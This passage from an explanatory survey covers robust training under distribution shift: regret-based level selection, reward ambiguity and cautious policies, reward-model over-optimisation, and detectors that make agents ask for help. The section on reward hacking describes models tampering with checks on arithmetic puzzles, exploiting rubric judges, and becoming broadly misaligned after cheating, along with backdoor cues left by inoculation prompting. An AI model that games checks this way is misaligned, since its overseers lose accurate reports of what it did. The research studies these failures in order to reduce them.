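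Below these shares, the agents trained with domain randomisation still did well on common levels and scored highly on the proxy goal in distinguishing levels, so they were competent but had the wrong goal. Longer training helped only a little. In Cheese on a Dish, domain randomisation eventually succeeded when 0.1 per cent of levels were distinguishing. With smaller shares, it did worse even after 1,500 million steps than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million.

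The thresholds also depend on what the agent sees. The experimenters marked the dish in six layers of the mouse's input and the cheese in only one, to make the dish easier to learn about. When they marked each in one layer, all the methods were fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels. The 1, 2 and 10 per cent figures are therefore specific to particular games and networks, and a designer can't carry them over to a new task.

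The regret-based methods usually replayed distinguishing levels far more often than the generator produced them. In Cheese in the Corner, all of these methods succeeded when 1 per cent of the generated levels were distinguishing, and some succeeded with fewer. ACCEL with the oracle was robust in all three environments at every non-zero share tested, down to 1 in 100,000. At that share, a run of 200 million steps with domain randomisation would include only about 16 distinguishing mazes, but ACCEL could fill its buffer with edited copies of the few it found. Some of the trained mice still did badly when the cheese was in particular positions.

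The exception was Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with the max-latest estimator did worse than domain randomisation. An agent seldom gets a high return by chance when there are only three chests, so the highest return it has achieved can be far below the best possible. The estimated regret is then low in exactly the levels that the agent needs. ACCEL's edits seem to have made this worse by giving the adversary more ways to follow a misleading estimate.

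### Estimating regret without an oracle

Other work has found similar problems with regret estimates. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, studied two common estimates in a simulated robot navigation task. One compares the highest return achieved in a level with the critic's predictions, and the other averages how much the agent outperformed those predictions. Neither reliably identified levels the agent could solve only sometimes, and much of the training went to levels it had already mastered. True regret worked well in settings where they could compute it, so the problem was with the estimates rather than regret itself.

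Rutherford and colleagues suggest choosing levels by learnability instead, which is p(1 − p) for a level that the agent solves with probability p. Learnability is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) notes that this equals the variance of the return if every return is either 0 or 1. Training on levels with high learnability beat domain randomisation and the regret-based methods in four environments. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) also uses learnability to select levels.

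In Mead and colleagues' mazes with keys and doors, however, learnability did poorly, and prioritised replay with either of the usual regret estimates did very badly. In a level without chance events, an agent can return to any state it has visited by repeating the same actions from the start. The best possible return is therefore at least the reward collected on the way to that state plus the discounted value of continuing from there. Mead and colleagues' own regret estimate takes the highest such figure over a stretch of the episode and subtracts what the agent went on to receive. It is large when the agent reaches a promising state but then collects little of the expected reward. With this estimate, prioritised replay performed best among the existing methods.

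In larger mazes, random generation rarely produced levels that required the key, so methods that depend on random generation did worse than others. Mead and colleagues' generator, DEGen, builds each part of the maze just before the agent sees it, which makes it easier to learn which parts were hard for the agent. DEGen did better than the replay methods in the larger mazes but took about four times as long to train.

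None of these 2024–26 studies tested agents with a proxy goal, and the better estimates may not help with such agents. If a mouse always goes to the corner and has never reached the cheese in a particular maze, its true regret there could be close to 1. But the maze's learnability is 0, and so is the max-latest estimate, because the highest return so far is 0. Mead and colleagues' estimate is also 0, because they set it to zero for any level the agent has never solved, in case the level is impossible. All three measures depend on the mouse sometimes finding the cheese by accident.

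### What the guarantee costs

If the agent can see the whole level, minimising the worst regret need not lower the training score by more than ε, since Theorem 2 also covers the training distribution. Consistent with this, every method in the experiments achieved high returns on the common levels of both cheese environments, whatever the share of distinguishing levels. The mice trained with domain randomisation could therefore have done better in distinguishing levels without doing much worse in common ones. The main drawback of the regret-based methods was computing time. A run took about 80 minutes, compared with 40 for domain randomisation, because the agent also had to play levels it didn't learn from.

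An agent performs worse if it cannot see which level it is in. The corner-first and sweeping mice see only the neighbouring squares, so they could not tell at the start whether the cheese was in the corner, 15 steps away, or somewhere else, 10 steps away.

| Policy | Regret, cheese in corner | Regret, cheese elsewhere | Average return, cheese in corner 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner-first | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
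| Sweeping | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.74 |

Minimising worst-case regret selects the sweeping mouse, which loses 0.10 of average return in training. Like worst-case return, this objective does not depend on how common each level is.

Partial observability also weakens the guarantee. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend Theorem 2 to this case by adding a term to the permitted loss. The term is the minimum worst-case regret minus the lowest average regret any policy could achieve on the deployment levels. If some levels have high regret that no policy can remove, the agent may do badly in other levels without violating the guarantee.

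*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) shows how this can stop learning altogether. In a T-shaped maze, the goal is at the left or right end and the agent cannot see which. It earns 1 for choosing the correct end and −1 for the wrong one. The best it can do against an adversary is to choose at random, which earns 0 on average and leaves a regret of 1. In ordinary mazes the agent can earn at most 0.9, so its regret is at most 0.9 even if it fails in all of them. The adversary therefore keeps choosing T-mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn, and the agent may never learn to solve ordinary ones. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

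Their refinement solves the problem in stages. The agent first minimises its worst regret as usual. It then keeps its behaviour fixed in every situation that can arise in the levels the adversary chose, and minimises the worst regret over the remaining levels. It repeats this second step until it has covered all the levels. They prove that the worst-case guarantee holds after each stage and that the worst regret among the remaining levels never rises.

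Their algorithm, ReMiDi, approximates this with several buffers, each of which rejects levels that the agent cannot tell apart from those in earlier buffers. In one test, the agent had to pull the correct one of 64 levers, and the adversary could hide the answer, which also multiplied the reward or penalty by ten. Guessing a hidden answer leaves a regret of about 19.7, while the worst possible regret with a visible answer is 2. The agent trained with robust prioritised replay saw almost only hidden answers and failed when the answer was visible. The agent trained with ReMiDi did equally well when the answer was hidden and was always right when it was visible.

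Beukman and colleagues designed their tests to produce stagnation, and they note that it has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. Imperfect regret estimates may have helped to prevent it. ReMiDi requires knowing which observations each level can produce, and this is often impractical. It also cannot remove the sweeping mouse's loss, because the two kinds of maze look the same when the mouse has to choose where to go.

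### What the designer has to supply

Theorem 2 covers only levels that the adversary can produce. If the training distribution contains no distinguishing levels, prioritised replay cannot find any, and ACCEL also fails if its edits never move the cheese. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that moved the cheese, ACCEL succeeded even though the original distribution contained no distinguishing levels. The designer had to let the cheese's position vary, but did not have to know that the mouse would prefer the corner. Varying the relevant feature is easy in a maze, but much harder for a robot whose simulator leaves out the feature that will change in the real world.

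The timing of the distinguishing levels may also matter. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach one coloured shape in a maze and then, in many cases, trained them further to reach another. Tests on 276 pairs of objects showed that preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. If both goals were red, for instance, the agents learned to value the new shape much less than if the colour had changed too. An agent that already goes to the corner might likewise learn less about cheese from levels that the designer adds later. However, Brown and Young changed the goal between stages rather than the mix of levels, so this still needs a direct test.

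The reward also has to be correct in the distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume this, but acknowledge that designers can make mistakes in such rare cases. Suppose that in one maze out of a thousand, a programming error gives a reward of 1 for pushing against a wall and nothing for reaching the cheese. Under domain randomisation, a mouse that always goes for the cheese loses only 0.001 of its average return, so training does little to change its behaviour. But its measured regret in the faulty mazes is close to 1. Once the adversary finds these mazes, it will replay them until the mouse learns to push against the wall.

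## Designing the reward

A reward can be right in every training level and wrong in a situation that never came up in training. A tester can't find this kind of error by checking the training levels, as they could with a programming error in one maze out of a thousand. Suppose a robot earns 20 points for bringing coffee to the living room and loses 1 point for every metre it travels. It trains in a house with nothing on the floors, then moves to a house where a vase stands on the shortest route. The designer never thought of vases, so the reward includes no penalty for breaking one, and the shortest route still scores highest.

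In CoinRun the reward was correct, but the agent learned to pursue something else. The coffee robot can learn its reward perfectly and still break the vase, because the reward doesn't penalise breaking it. Training longer in the same house or reaching a higher training score therefore wouldn't help.

### Three rewards that fit the same training

The designer might have meant any of several rewards. Suppose three candidates are equally likely, and they agree about coffee and distance but deduct 0, 1 or 8 points for a broken vase. The short route is 10 metres long, and a route that avoids the vase is 14 metres.

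| Route | Vase costs 0 | Vase costs 1 | Vase costs 8 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 9 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Long | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A robot that maximises the average result takes the short route, while a cautious robot, which maximises the worst result, takes the long one. The cautious robot scores 4 points less than the other if the vase is worthless and 4 points more if it is precious. Over the three candidates, it scores 1 point less on average.

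In the training house, the three candidates agree on the score of every route, so both robots take the short route and caution does not reduce performance. The robust policies for uncertain environments, by contrast, could be cautious even in the training environment, because their uncertainty sets covered it too.

Langosco and colleagues note that this kind of ambiguity was already known from research on inferring rewards from people's behaviour. Inferring the reward from many similar tasks does not reliably resolve it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives the example of an agent that has played many racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road. The agent might wrongly conclude that leaving the road also matters little when the stakes are higher.

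### Inverse reward design

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat the reward a designer wrote as evidence about the reward the designer meant. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment, and assume nothing about how those rewards perform in other environments.

In their model, a reward is a list of weights w, one for each feature of the robot's behaviour, such as metres travelled or vases broken. Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote, and let φ̃ be the average feature counts when the robot follows w̃ in training. If w is the true reward, the behaviour that w̃ produces is really worth w·φ̃, which is each count multiplied by its true weight and added up. Bayes' rule then gives

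P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here P(w) is the prior, and β is larger for a more skilful designer. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written.

In the training house, the robot breaks no vases, whatever reward the designer writes. The weight on vases therefore drops out of both the exponential and Z(w), so its posterior distribution is the same as its prior. The weight on distance stays in both, and the formula gives a low probability to values that favour long walks, because a designer who wanted long walks would be unlikely to write a reward that makes the robot hurry.

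A robot that maximises the average of the possible rewards ignores its uncertainty about them, because the average of several sets of weights is just another set of weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of possible rewards and plan for the worst of them. However, the worst case depends on where each reward has its zero. If an engineer happens to code all the features of one action as 0, the robot will choose that action unless the alternative is better under every sampled reward. Of the zero points they compared, the average features of the training behaviour worked best, and this choice makes an uncertain robot try to behave much as it did in training.

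"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on grid maps with a target to reach. The designer had planned for dirt and grass but not for lava, which covered 5 per cent of each test map. A robot that took the written reward literally could drive through the lava, while a robot that used inverse reward design usually went round it. The method also worked when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers describing each square. It did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target.

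The method of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can lose reward by being cautious when there is no danger. They point out that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava. The method also requires rewards that are weighted sums of known features, and it has to solve a planning problem for each reward it considers.

### Learning to be cautious

In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) did without the list of features. They trained 2,000 neural networks to predict the reward, each with different random starting weights and the examples in a different order. Like LEEP, their method treats disagreement between the networks as a sign of uncertainty, in this case about the reward.

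An algorithm called k-of-N counterfactual regret minimisation produces the policy. In each of 100 rounds, it draws N of the networks at random, picks the k of them under which the current policy earns least, and adjusts the policy to do better under those k. If k equals N, the policy maximises the average reward across the networks. If k is 1 and N is large, it maximises the reward in something close to the worst case. With the three coffee rewards as the sample, k = 1 and k = 2 both lead to the long route, since the short route averages only 5.5 under its two worst rewards. With k = 3, the robot takes the short route.

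In the first task, the agent sees a handwritten digit and gets a reward of 1 for naming it correctly and 0 for a mistake. It can also ask for help, which always gives a reward of 0.25. After training on digits, it is shown pictures of clothes or letters.

Suppose each network predicts a reward of either 1 or 0 for the most promising guess, and a share q of the networks predict 1. With k = 1 and N = 20, the guess is worth q²⁰, the probability that all 20 networks drawn predict 1. Asking for help is better if q²⁰ is below 0.25, which happens when q is below 93 per cent. An agent that maximises the average predicted reward asks for help only if q is below 25 per cent.

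The table shows how often the agents asked for help. The experimenters computed one cautious policy for all the pictures in a set, and also a separate cautious policy for each picture.

| Agent | Digits | Clothes | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts a single network | almost never | about 2% | about 1% |
| 1-of-20, one policy for all pictures | almost never | 29% | 6% |
| 1-of-20, a separate policy for each picture | 2% | 89% | 68% |

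Separate policies are more cautious because the algorithm can pick the networks that are most pessimistic about each picture. The letters that the most cautious agent did guess at usually looked like digits, such as an o or an s.

Every agent correctly named between 96 and 99 per cent of new digits. Asking for help on 2 per cent of the digits loses at most 0.015 points per picture, so caution barely reduced the in-distribution score. The experiment cannot show whether caution increased the reward on clothes and letters, because no reward was defined for them.

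Other versions of the task had no action that was always safe. In one, answering 9 earned 10 points if correct and lost 1.22 if wrong, while answering 0 earned 1 point if correct and lost 0.22 if wrong. A blind guess at any digit lost 0.1 points on average, but guessing a low digit risked a smaller loss. When shown clothes instead of digits, the cautious agents chose lower digits than the others did. In another version, asking for help was useful only when a signal in the input showed that help was available. The cautious agents asked often when the signal was on and essentially never when it was off.

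The agent's caution also depends on enough ordinary training. When the experimenters added noise to the rewards and trained the networks on 1 per cent of the digits, planning for the worst case no longer made the agent ask for help, because the networks hadn't learned that asking reliably gives a reward of 0.25. With 10 per cent of the digits, planning for the worst case made the agent ask for help again.

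The last task was a simple driving game. The car earned 1 point for each square it moved forward and lost 2 points for each square of ditch it drove over. If it hit an obstacle, it lost points equal to twice its speed. Obstacles appeared only in the ditches during training, but also on the road during the test. Ordinary agents nearly always drove at full speed. More cautious agents drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, because some of the networks had generalised the penalty for obstacles in the ditch to obstacles on the road. If the new obstacles had been harmless, such as empty plastic bags, a car that slowed from three squares per move to two would have lost a third of its reward with no benefit.

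These tasks are tiny, and the algorithm assumes that the agent knows how the environment responds to its actions. The paper's guarantee is also weak. For the digit task, with 100 rounds and 95 per cent confidence, it places the best of the computed policies within 1.64 points of the ideal cautious one, a margin wider than the task's whole reward range of 0 to 1.

In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) trained a simulated robot to water plants in a room where it could observe its reward in only one half. The robot learned to water ordinary plants correctly in both halves, but it also watered cacti, which stood only in the half where it could not observe the penalty for watering them.

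In a further test, the robot could learn about cacti but then met kinds of plant it had never seen. A robot with a single reward model watered one of these kinds about four times per episode, though the figure varied widely between runs. A cautious policy with k = 1 and N = 10 watered it about a fifth as often, while watering ordinary plants 16 to 29 per cent more often than the single-model robot did. It probably watered ordinary plants more because 500 networks are more accurate than one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of caution. A milder policy with k = 5 and N = 10 watered the unfamiliar kind almost as rarely. If the new plants had needed water, both cautious policies would have let them dry out.

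### Asking about behaviour before it happens

A person can also settle some of the uncertainty in advance. Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, describe ReQueST, a DeepMind method that asks a user to rate imagined behaviour before the agent does anything. It starts with a model of how the environment works, learned from random movements or safe demonstrations. It uses this model to generate four kinds of behaviour:

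- behaviour about which several reward models disagree most
- behaviour with the highest predicted reward, which can expose predictions that are too high
- behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, which may include unsafe states
- behaviour unlike anything the user has rated so far.

The user rates each step, a neural network learns to predict the ratings, and the agent then plans its actions with this network.

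One test used a square area with a goal near the lower left corner and a trap near the upper right. In training, the agent started at the lower left, so methods that learn only from the agent's own runs found the goal at once and never learned about the trap. In testing, it started at the upper right. With enough questions, ReQueST's crash rate fell from about 90 per cent to roughly zero, while the rival methods kept crashing in 70 to 90 per cent of runs. ReQueST reached the goal in about 60 to 80 per cent of runs, and in most of the others it missed the goal without crashing.

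This does not reduce the agent's training reward. It does take the user's time, although in these experiments a program simulated the user. The environment model must also be able to produce the relevant situation. For example, a model built from recordings of houses without vases could not produce a broken vase for the user to see.

### Optimising a flawed reward too far

The rewards discussed so far failed in situations that training never covered, but a flawed reward can also fail because training works too well. OpenAI describes a boat-racing game in which an agent earned points for hitting targets along the route. The agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly. It never finished the race, yet it scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average.

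For a language model, the reward often comes from a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. This network is a proxy for what people want, and optimising a proxy can go wrong. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers, whose true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward mixes quality with an irrelevant trait that is strongest in the third answer. The rewards come to 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst answer gets the highest reward.

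Suppose the model initially gives these answers 50, 49 and 1 per cent of the time. Training multiplies each probability by exp(reward/λ) and rescales them so they add up to 1. A smaller λ means stronger optimisation.

| λ | Average reward | Average true quality | Share of the third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.552 | 0.748 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.594 | 0.833 | 2% |
| 0.03 | 0.620 | 0.879 | 4% |
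| 0.01 | 0.623 | 0.836 | 13% |
| 0.002 | 0.640 | 0.401 | 99.8% |

At first, training mostly shifts probability from the second answer to the first, which improves both columns. After that, training can increase the reward further only by making the worst answer more likely, which researchers call over-optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller proxy models on the labels. They then optimised language models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

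Let d be the square root of the KL divergence of the trained policy from the starting one. Where the method was to generate n answers and keep the one the proxy scored highest, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

with α and β fitted to the data. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β. A policy with four times the KL divergence that gives the best result is therefore no better than the model it started from. The formula had been fitted to samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

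Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly learned anything. A larger language model gained less from training but did not over-optimise more. In that set-up, penalising KL divergence had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier.

Random error in the proxy cannot by itself explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. If the proxy were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of the same variance, each extra point of proxy score would bring half a point of true reward on average, so the gold score would never fall. The decline must have another cause as well, such as errors concentrated in the unusual answers that optimisation favours.

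Optimising a flawed proxy does not always make true quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that is always too high by the same amount still ranks answers perfectly, so optimising it does no harm. Depending on where the proxy's errors lie, true quality can also decline from the start, or decline and then recover.

### How far to optimise

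Gao and colleagues did not find a clear rule for how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They prove, for a simplified model in which answers have normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ, that the gain in true reward is at most

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

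K is the permitted KL divergence from the starting policy, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

K should make the two terms inside the brackets roughly equal. A smaller K leaves some of the information in the data unused, while a larger K means the policy moves further from its starting point than the data can justify. With p = 0.01, 3,000 comparisons justify a K of about 4.1 and a gain of at most 2.9σ. With 300,000 comparisons, these figures rise to 8.7 and 4.2σ, so a hundred times as much data raises the limit on the gain by less than half.

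The theorem sets an upper limit but does not predict when performance will fall. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, the predicted growth with the square root of log M explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. Collecting fresh human feedback and retraining the reward model also slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

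### A harder target to exploit

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same rise and fall with a different kind of reward, in which a language model (the judge) checks each answer against a list of criteria (the rubric). They trained models on medical and science questions and tested them on separate benchmarks, scoring the answers with both the training judge and a stronger one. On the medical benchmark, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2 per cent after about 240 steps and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72 per cent. On the science benchmark, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

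Their remedy is to leave out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that a trick that satisfies one criterion is not always rewarded. The table compares ordinary training with a version that omits about half of the criteria. Scores are percentages averaged over steps 400 to 600, and each cell shows ordinary training first.

| Model size and subject | Training reward | Stronger judge, separate benchmark |
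|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medicine | 98.0 / 97.6 | 28.2 / 30.1 |
| 8 billion, science | 94.8 / 95.7 | 50.4 / 57.4 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 96.9 / 96.8 | 23.2 / 26.2 |
| 4 billion, science | 96.2 / 96.8 | 41.6 / 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 97.2 / 96.6 | 16.3 / 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 92.7 / 92.2 | 34.4 / 37.8 |

Out-of-distribution results improved without a noticeable drop in training reward, which never changed by more than a point and rose in two cases.

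Stopping training early would have helped more than dropout, which slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 67.5 per cent with ordinary training, while the runs with dropout finished at about 53 per cent. But to stop at the right moment, a developer has to pay for regular checks by the stronger judge, which costs about 20 times as much to run as the training judge.

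*STAR-GRPO* (2026) uses a second judge to estimate how reliable each of the training judge's scores is, and gives unreliable scores less influence on training. This method lowered the training judge's score from 0.564 to 0.549, while quality according to an independent judge rose from 0.271 to 0.317. The drop probably matters little, because the training judge also credited fewer things that the independent judge rejected.

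### When bad habits spread

A model that earns reward by cheating on one kind of task may start to misbehave on others. Researchers call broad misconduct that results from narrow training "emergent misalignment". In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues studied it in models that had learned reward hacking during production reinforcement learning, the kind a company uses for its real products.

Other kinds of narrow training can have the same effect. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on harmful advice about extreme sports, translated into French. They then tested it by collecting ten answers to each of 48 standard questions on other topics. They wanted the model to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned in general, but ordinary fine-tuning also made it misaligned.

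A simple remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt asks for the unwanted behaviour or presents it as acceptable. The developer removes this text before the model goes into use. When the model cheats in training, it is doing what the prompt calls for, so training puts less pressure on it to change how it behaves without such a prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues, as cited by Riché and colleagues, report that this reduced the emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75 to 90 per cent.

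*Countdown-Code* (2026) tested the method on arithmetic puzzles that a model could pass by tampering with the check instead of finding the answer. When a sentence in the training prompt hinted at the loophole, two models exploited it in nearly 100 per cent of training attempts. The cheating almost disappeared once the experimenters removed the sentence.

Inoculation therefore doesn't require a lower training score, because the model is still free to cheat in training. But a model that cheats on nearly every puzzle gets hardly any practice at solving them, and a perfect score doesn't show whether it can solve them.

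*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a related method that labels training examples according to how the answers will be evaluated. The model is meant to learn how behaviour should differ between weak and strong evaluation, and then to behave well when the label indicates strong evaluation. The evidence so far is two small experiments.

### Replacing the prompt with an adapter

Riché and colleagues list several weaknesses of inoculation prompting. It works poorly if no prompt can elicit the unwanted behaviour. In reinforcement learning, it can lead the model to try bad strategies more often. It can also suppress wanted behaviour. Finally, it can leave a backdoor, a cue in the prompt that brings the unwanted behaviour back. Even an instruction not to be malicious can act as a cue, because it shares words with the inoculation prompt.

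Their alternative uses adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers can attach to a model and remove again. Training has three steps:

1. Train one adapter to produce only the unwanted behaviour, using unrelated examples.
2. Attach and freeze it, then train a second adapter on the real task, whose examples contain both wanted and unwanted behaviour.
3. Remove the first adapter and use the model with only the second.

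The first adapter already supplies the unwanted behaviour in step 2, so training puts less pressure on the second adapter to learn it. A frozen adapter with random weights had no such effect, and one trained on a different behaviour worked much less well.

The experiments covered nine combinations of wanted and unwanted behaviour. In the French example, the adapter reduced misalignment more than inoculation prompting did, and the model learned to answer in French about equally well with either method. The adapter method also worked where no prompt could elicit the behaviour, such as when the examples were in a cipher the model did not yet know. In tests of three combinations, the basic version of the method left no new backdoors, while inoculation prompting left many.

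On average across all nine combinations, however, the basic version also suppressed more of the wanted behaviour than inoculation prompting did. Two variants, which learn when to weaken the first adapter, retained more of the wanted behaviour but suppressed less of the unwanted behaviour and left more backdoors. This looks like a real trade-off among the methods tested, although the averages are very uncertain.

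All nine combinations used supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model would generate its own training examples with the first adapter attached. If that adapter already makes the model cheat, it could fill the training data with cheating, leaving the second adapter few honest solutions to learn from. An inoculation prompt can cause a similar problem.

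## Stopping or asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Nobody can train an agent on every situation it will meet, and people cannot check every action of a large number of agents. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut therefore suggests a research agenda in which agents follow their ordinary policy in familiar situations and stop or ask a supervisor in unfamiliar ones. Ordinary performance then suffers only when an agent mistakes a familiar situation for an unfamiliar one.

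### When to ask

Suppose acting pays 1 if the agent is right and −9 if it is wrong, while asking for help always pays 0.5. If the agent is right with probability p, acting is worth

p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9

This is more than 0.5 only if p is above 0.95, so an agent that is 90 per cent sure should ask, even though it would probably have been right.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for success, −9 for failure and 0.5 for asking for help. If its true chance of success is 97 per cent, acting has an expected reward of 0.7, so asking unnecessarily loses 0.2. Failing to ask when help is needed can lose far more. With a 60 per cent chance of success, acting has an expected reward of −3, which is 3.5 less than the reward for asking.

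False alarms can still lose more in total than correct alarms gain, because familiar situations are more common. Suppose 1 situation in 100 is unfamiliar, and the agent has a 60 per cent chance of success in unfamiliar situations and a 97 per cent chance in familiar ones. Each correct alarm gains 3.5 and each false alarm loses 0.2. A detector that catches 95 per cent of the unfamiliar situations then gains an average of 0.01 × 0.95 × 3.5 = 0.033 per situation. If it also raises an alarm in a share f of the familiar situations, it loses an average of 0.99 × 0.2 × f. The detector is therefore worth having only if f is below about 17 per cent.

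### Detecting the unfamiliar

Most detectors compute a score at each step and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. They differ in what they measure:

- **Output confidence.** The agent asks if the probability of its most likely action is unusually low compared with training.
- **Ensemble disagreement.** Several networks, trained on different samples of the same experience, predict what will happen next. If three of them predict speeds of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, the variance is 0.007. If they predict 1, 2 and 3, it is 0.67, a hundred times as large.
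- **Density.** The detector estimates how common each state was in training and raises an alarm in rare ones.
- **Prediction error.** A model predicts the next state from the present state and the action, and the detector measures how far the prediction was from what happened.

A model's confidence can be useful even if it is wrong as a probability. If a model is always 90 per cent confident when it is right and 80 per cent confident when it is wrong, a threshold of 85 per cent perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. Plaut and co-authors tested 15 language models on multiple-choice questions and found that the probabilities from models fine-tuned for chat were poorly calibrated but still helped to predict which answers were right. A designer therefore has to set the threshold from data rather than apply the 95 per cent rule directly to a model's confidence.

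*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander controlled by a DQN agent. The detectors were fitted to 30 normal runs, then tested on runs in which one of nine faults began a third of the way through. The table shows the best detector for seven of the faults. A ranking score of 1 means the detector always scores faulty steps above normal ones, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The false-alarm rate is for a threshold that catches 95 per cent of faulty steps. The delay is the average number of steps before the detector raised an alarm at its own preset threshold, and 334 means it never did.

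| Fault | Best detector | Ranking score | False alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy readings | Statistics of recent steps | 0.999 | 0% | 0 |
| Readings jump to a new range | Density | 0.997 | 1% | 0 |
| Engine command sticks | Density | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| Movements magnified | Prediction error | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Movements magnified gradually | Prediction error | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
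| Readings arrive late | Prediction error | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Movements magnified only when the main engine fires | Prediction error | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |

The two faults left out of the table, missing readings and scrambled readings, were as easy to detect as noise. Even with the best detector for each fault, only four of the nine faults are therefore clearly below the 17 per cent limit from the example, and a designer would not know in advance which fault to expect. Late readings are hard to detect because each one is a normal reading from a few steps earlier. Smaller changes are also harder to detect. The prediction-error detector had a ranking score of 0.927 when the fault multiplied each movement by 2.2, but only 0.608 when the multiplier was 1.15.

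The long delays are partly due to the choice of threshold. The prediction-error detector raised an alarm only if the error exceeded the largest error in a set of normal runs, which prevents most false alarms but misses many faults.

Mittag and colleagues also found that a detector can seem good merely because its score changes over time. One detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart, had a ranking score of 0.90 when they compared steps after the fault with steps before it. But the detector's score also rose late in normal runs. When they compared faulty and normal steps from the same point in the run, the ranking score fell to 0.54.

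### Asking for help in CoinRun

A moved coin is a harder test than a broken sensor, because the agent still plays competently as it runs past the coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained one agent on levels with the coin always at the end and an expert agent on levels with the coin in random places. They then tested the first agent on 1,000 levels with moved coins. Whenever it asked for help, the expert chose its next action.

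Asking for help when confidence was low worked better than never asking, with all five confidence measures tested. But the agent mostly asked at the far wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely at the coin itself. When the threshold was set at the 20th percentile of confidence levels in training, the agent asked in about 20 per cent of test steps, so overall it was about as confident with the coin in the wrong place as it had been in training.

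A more elaborate detector, Deep SVDD, trains a network to map familiar observations close to a single point and measures how far from that point a new observation lands. Deep SVDD and asking for help at random, with the same probability at every step, both beat the confidence measures and did about equally well. Trinh and colleagues suspect random timing works because it spreads the help over the whole level, so some of it comes before the agent passes the coin.

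Two further policies were trained on the test levels themselves to find out how much better an agent could do at deciding when to ask for help. The one that saw the game's pictures asked in 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was in view and never when it was not. The other saw only the first agent's internal features, and it asked more often when the coin was absent (13.4 per cent of steps) than when it was present (6.1 per cent). It tended to ask near ledges, where the coin often was. The first agent's network had apparently kept no information about the coin, consistent with the earlier finding that the coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates. If an agent's network keeps no such information, no threshold on its internal state can reliably detect that the coin has moved.

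In a follow-up by Pavel Czempin and colleagues (2026), which Plaut summarises, the expert took over for the rest of the level once the agent asked for help. The two best methods were a confidence threshold and asking with a fixed probability at each step. Ensembles and Deep SVDD did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level whether to hand over. Confidence thresholds may have done better than in the 2024 study because an expert who takes over at the far wall can go back for the coin, while one who supplies a single action can't.

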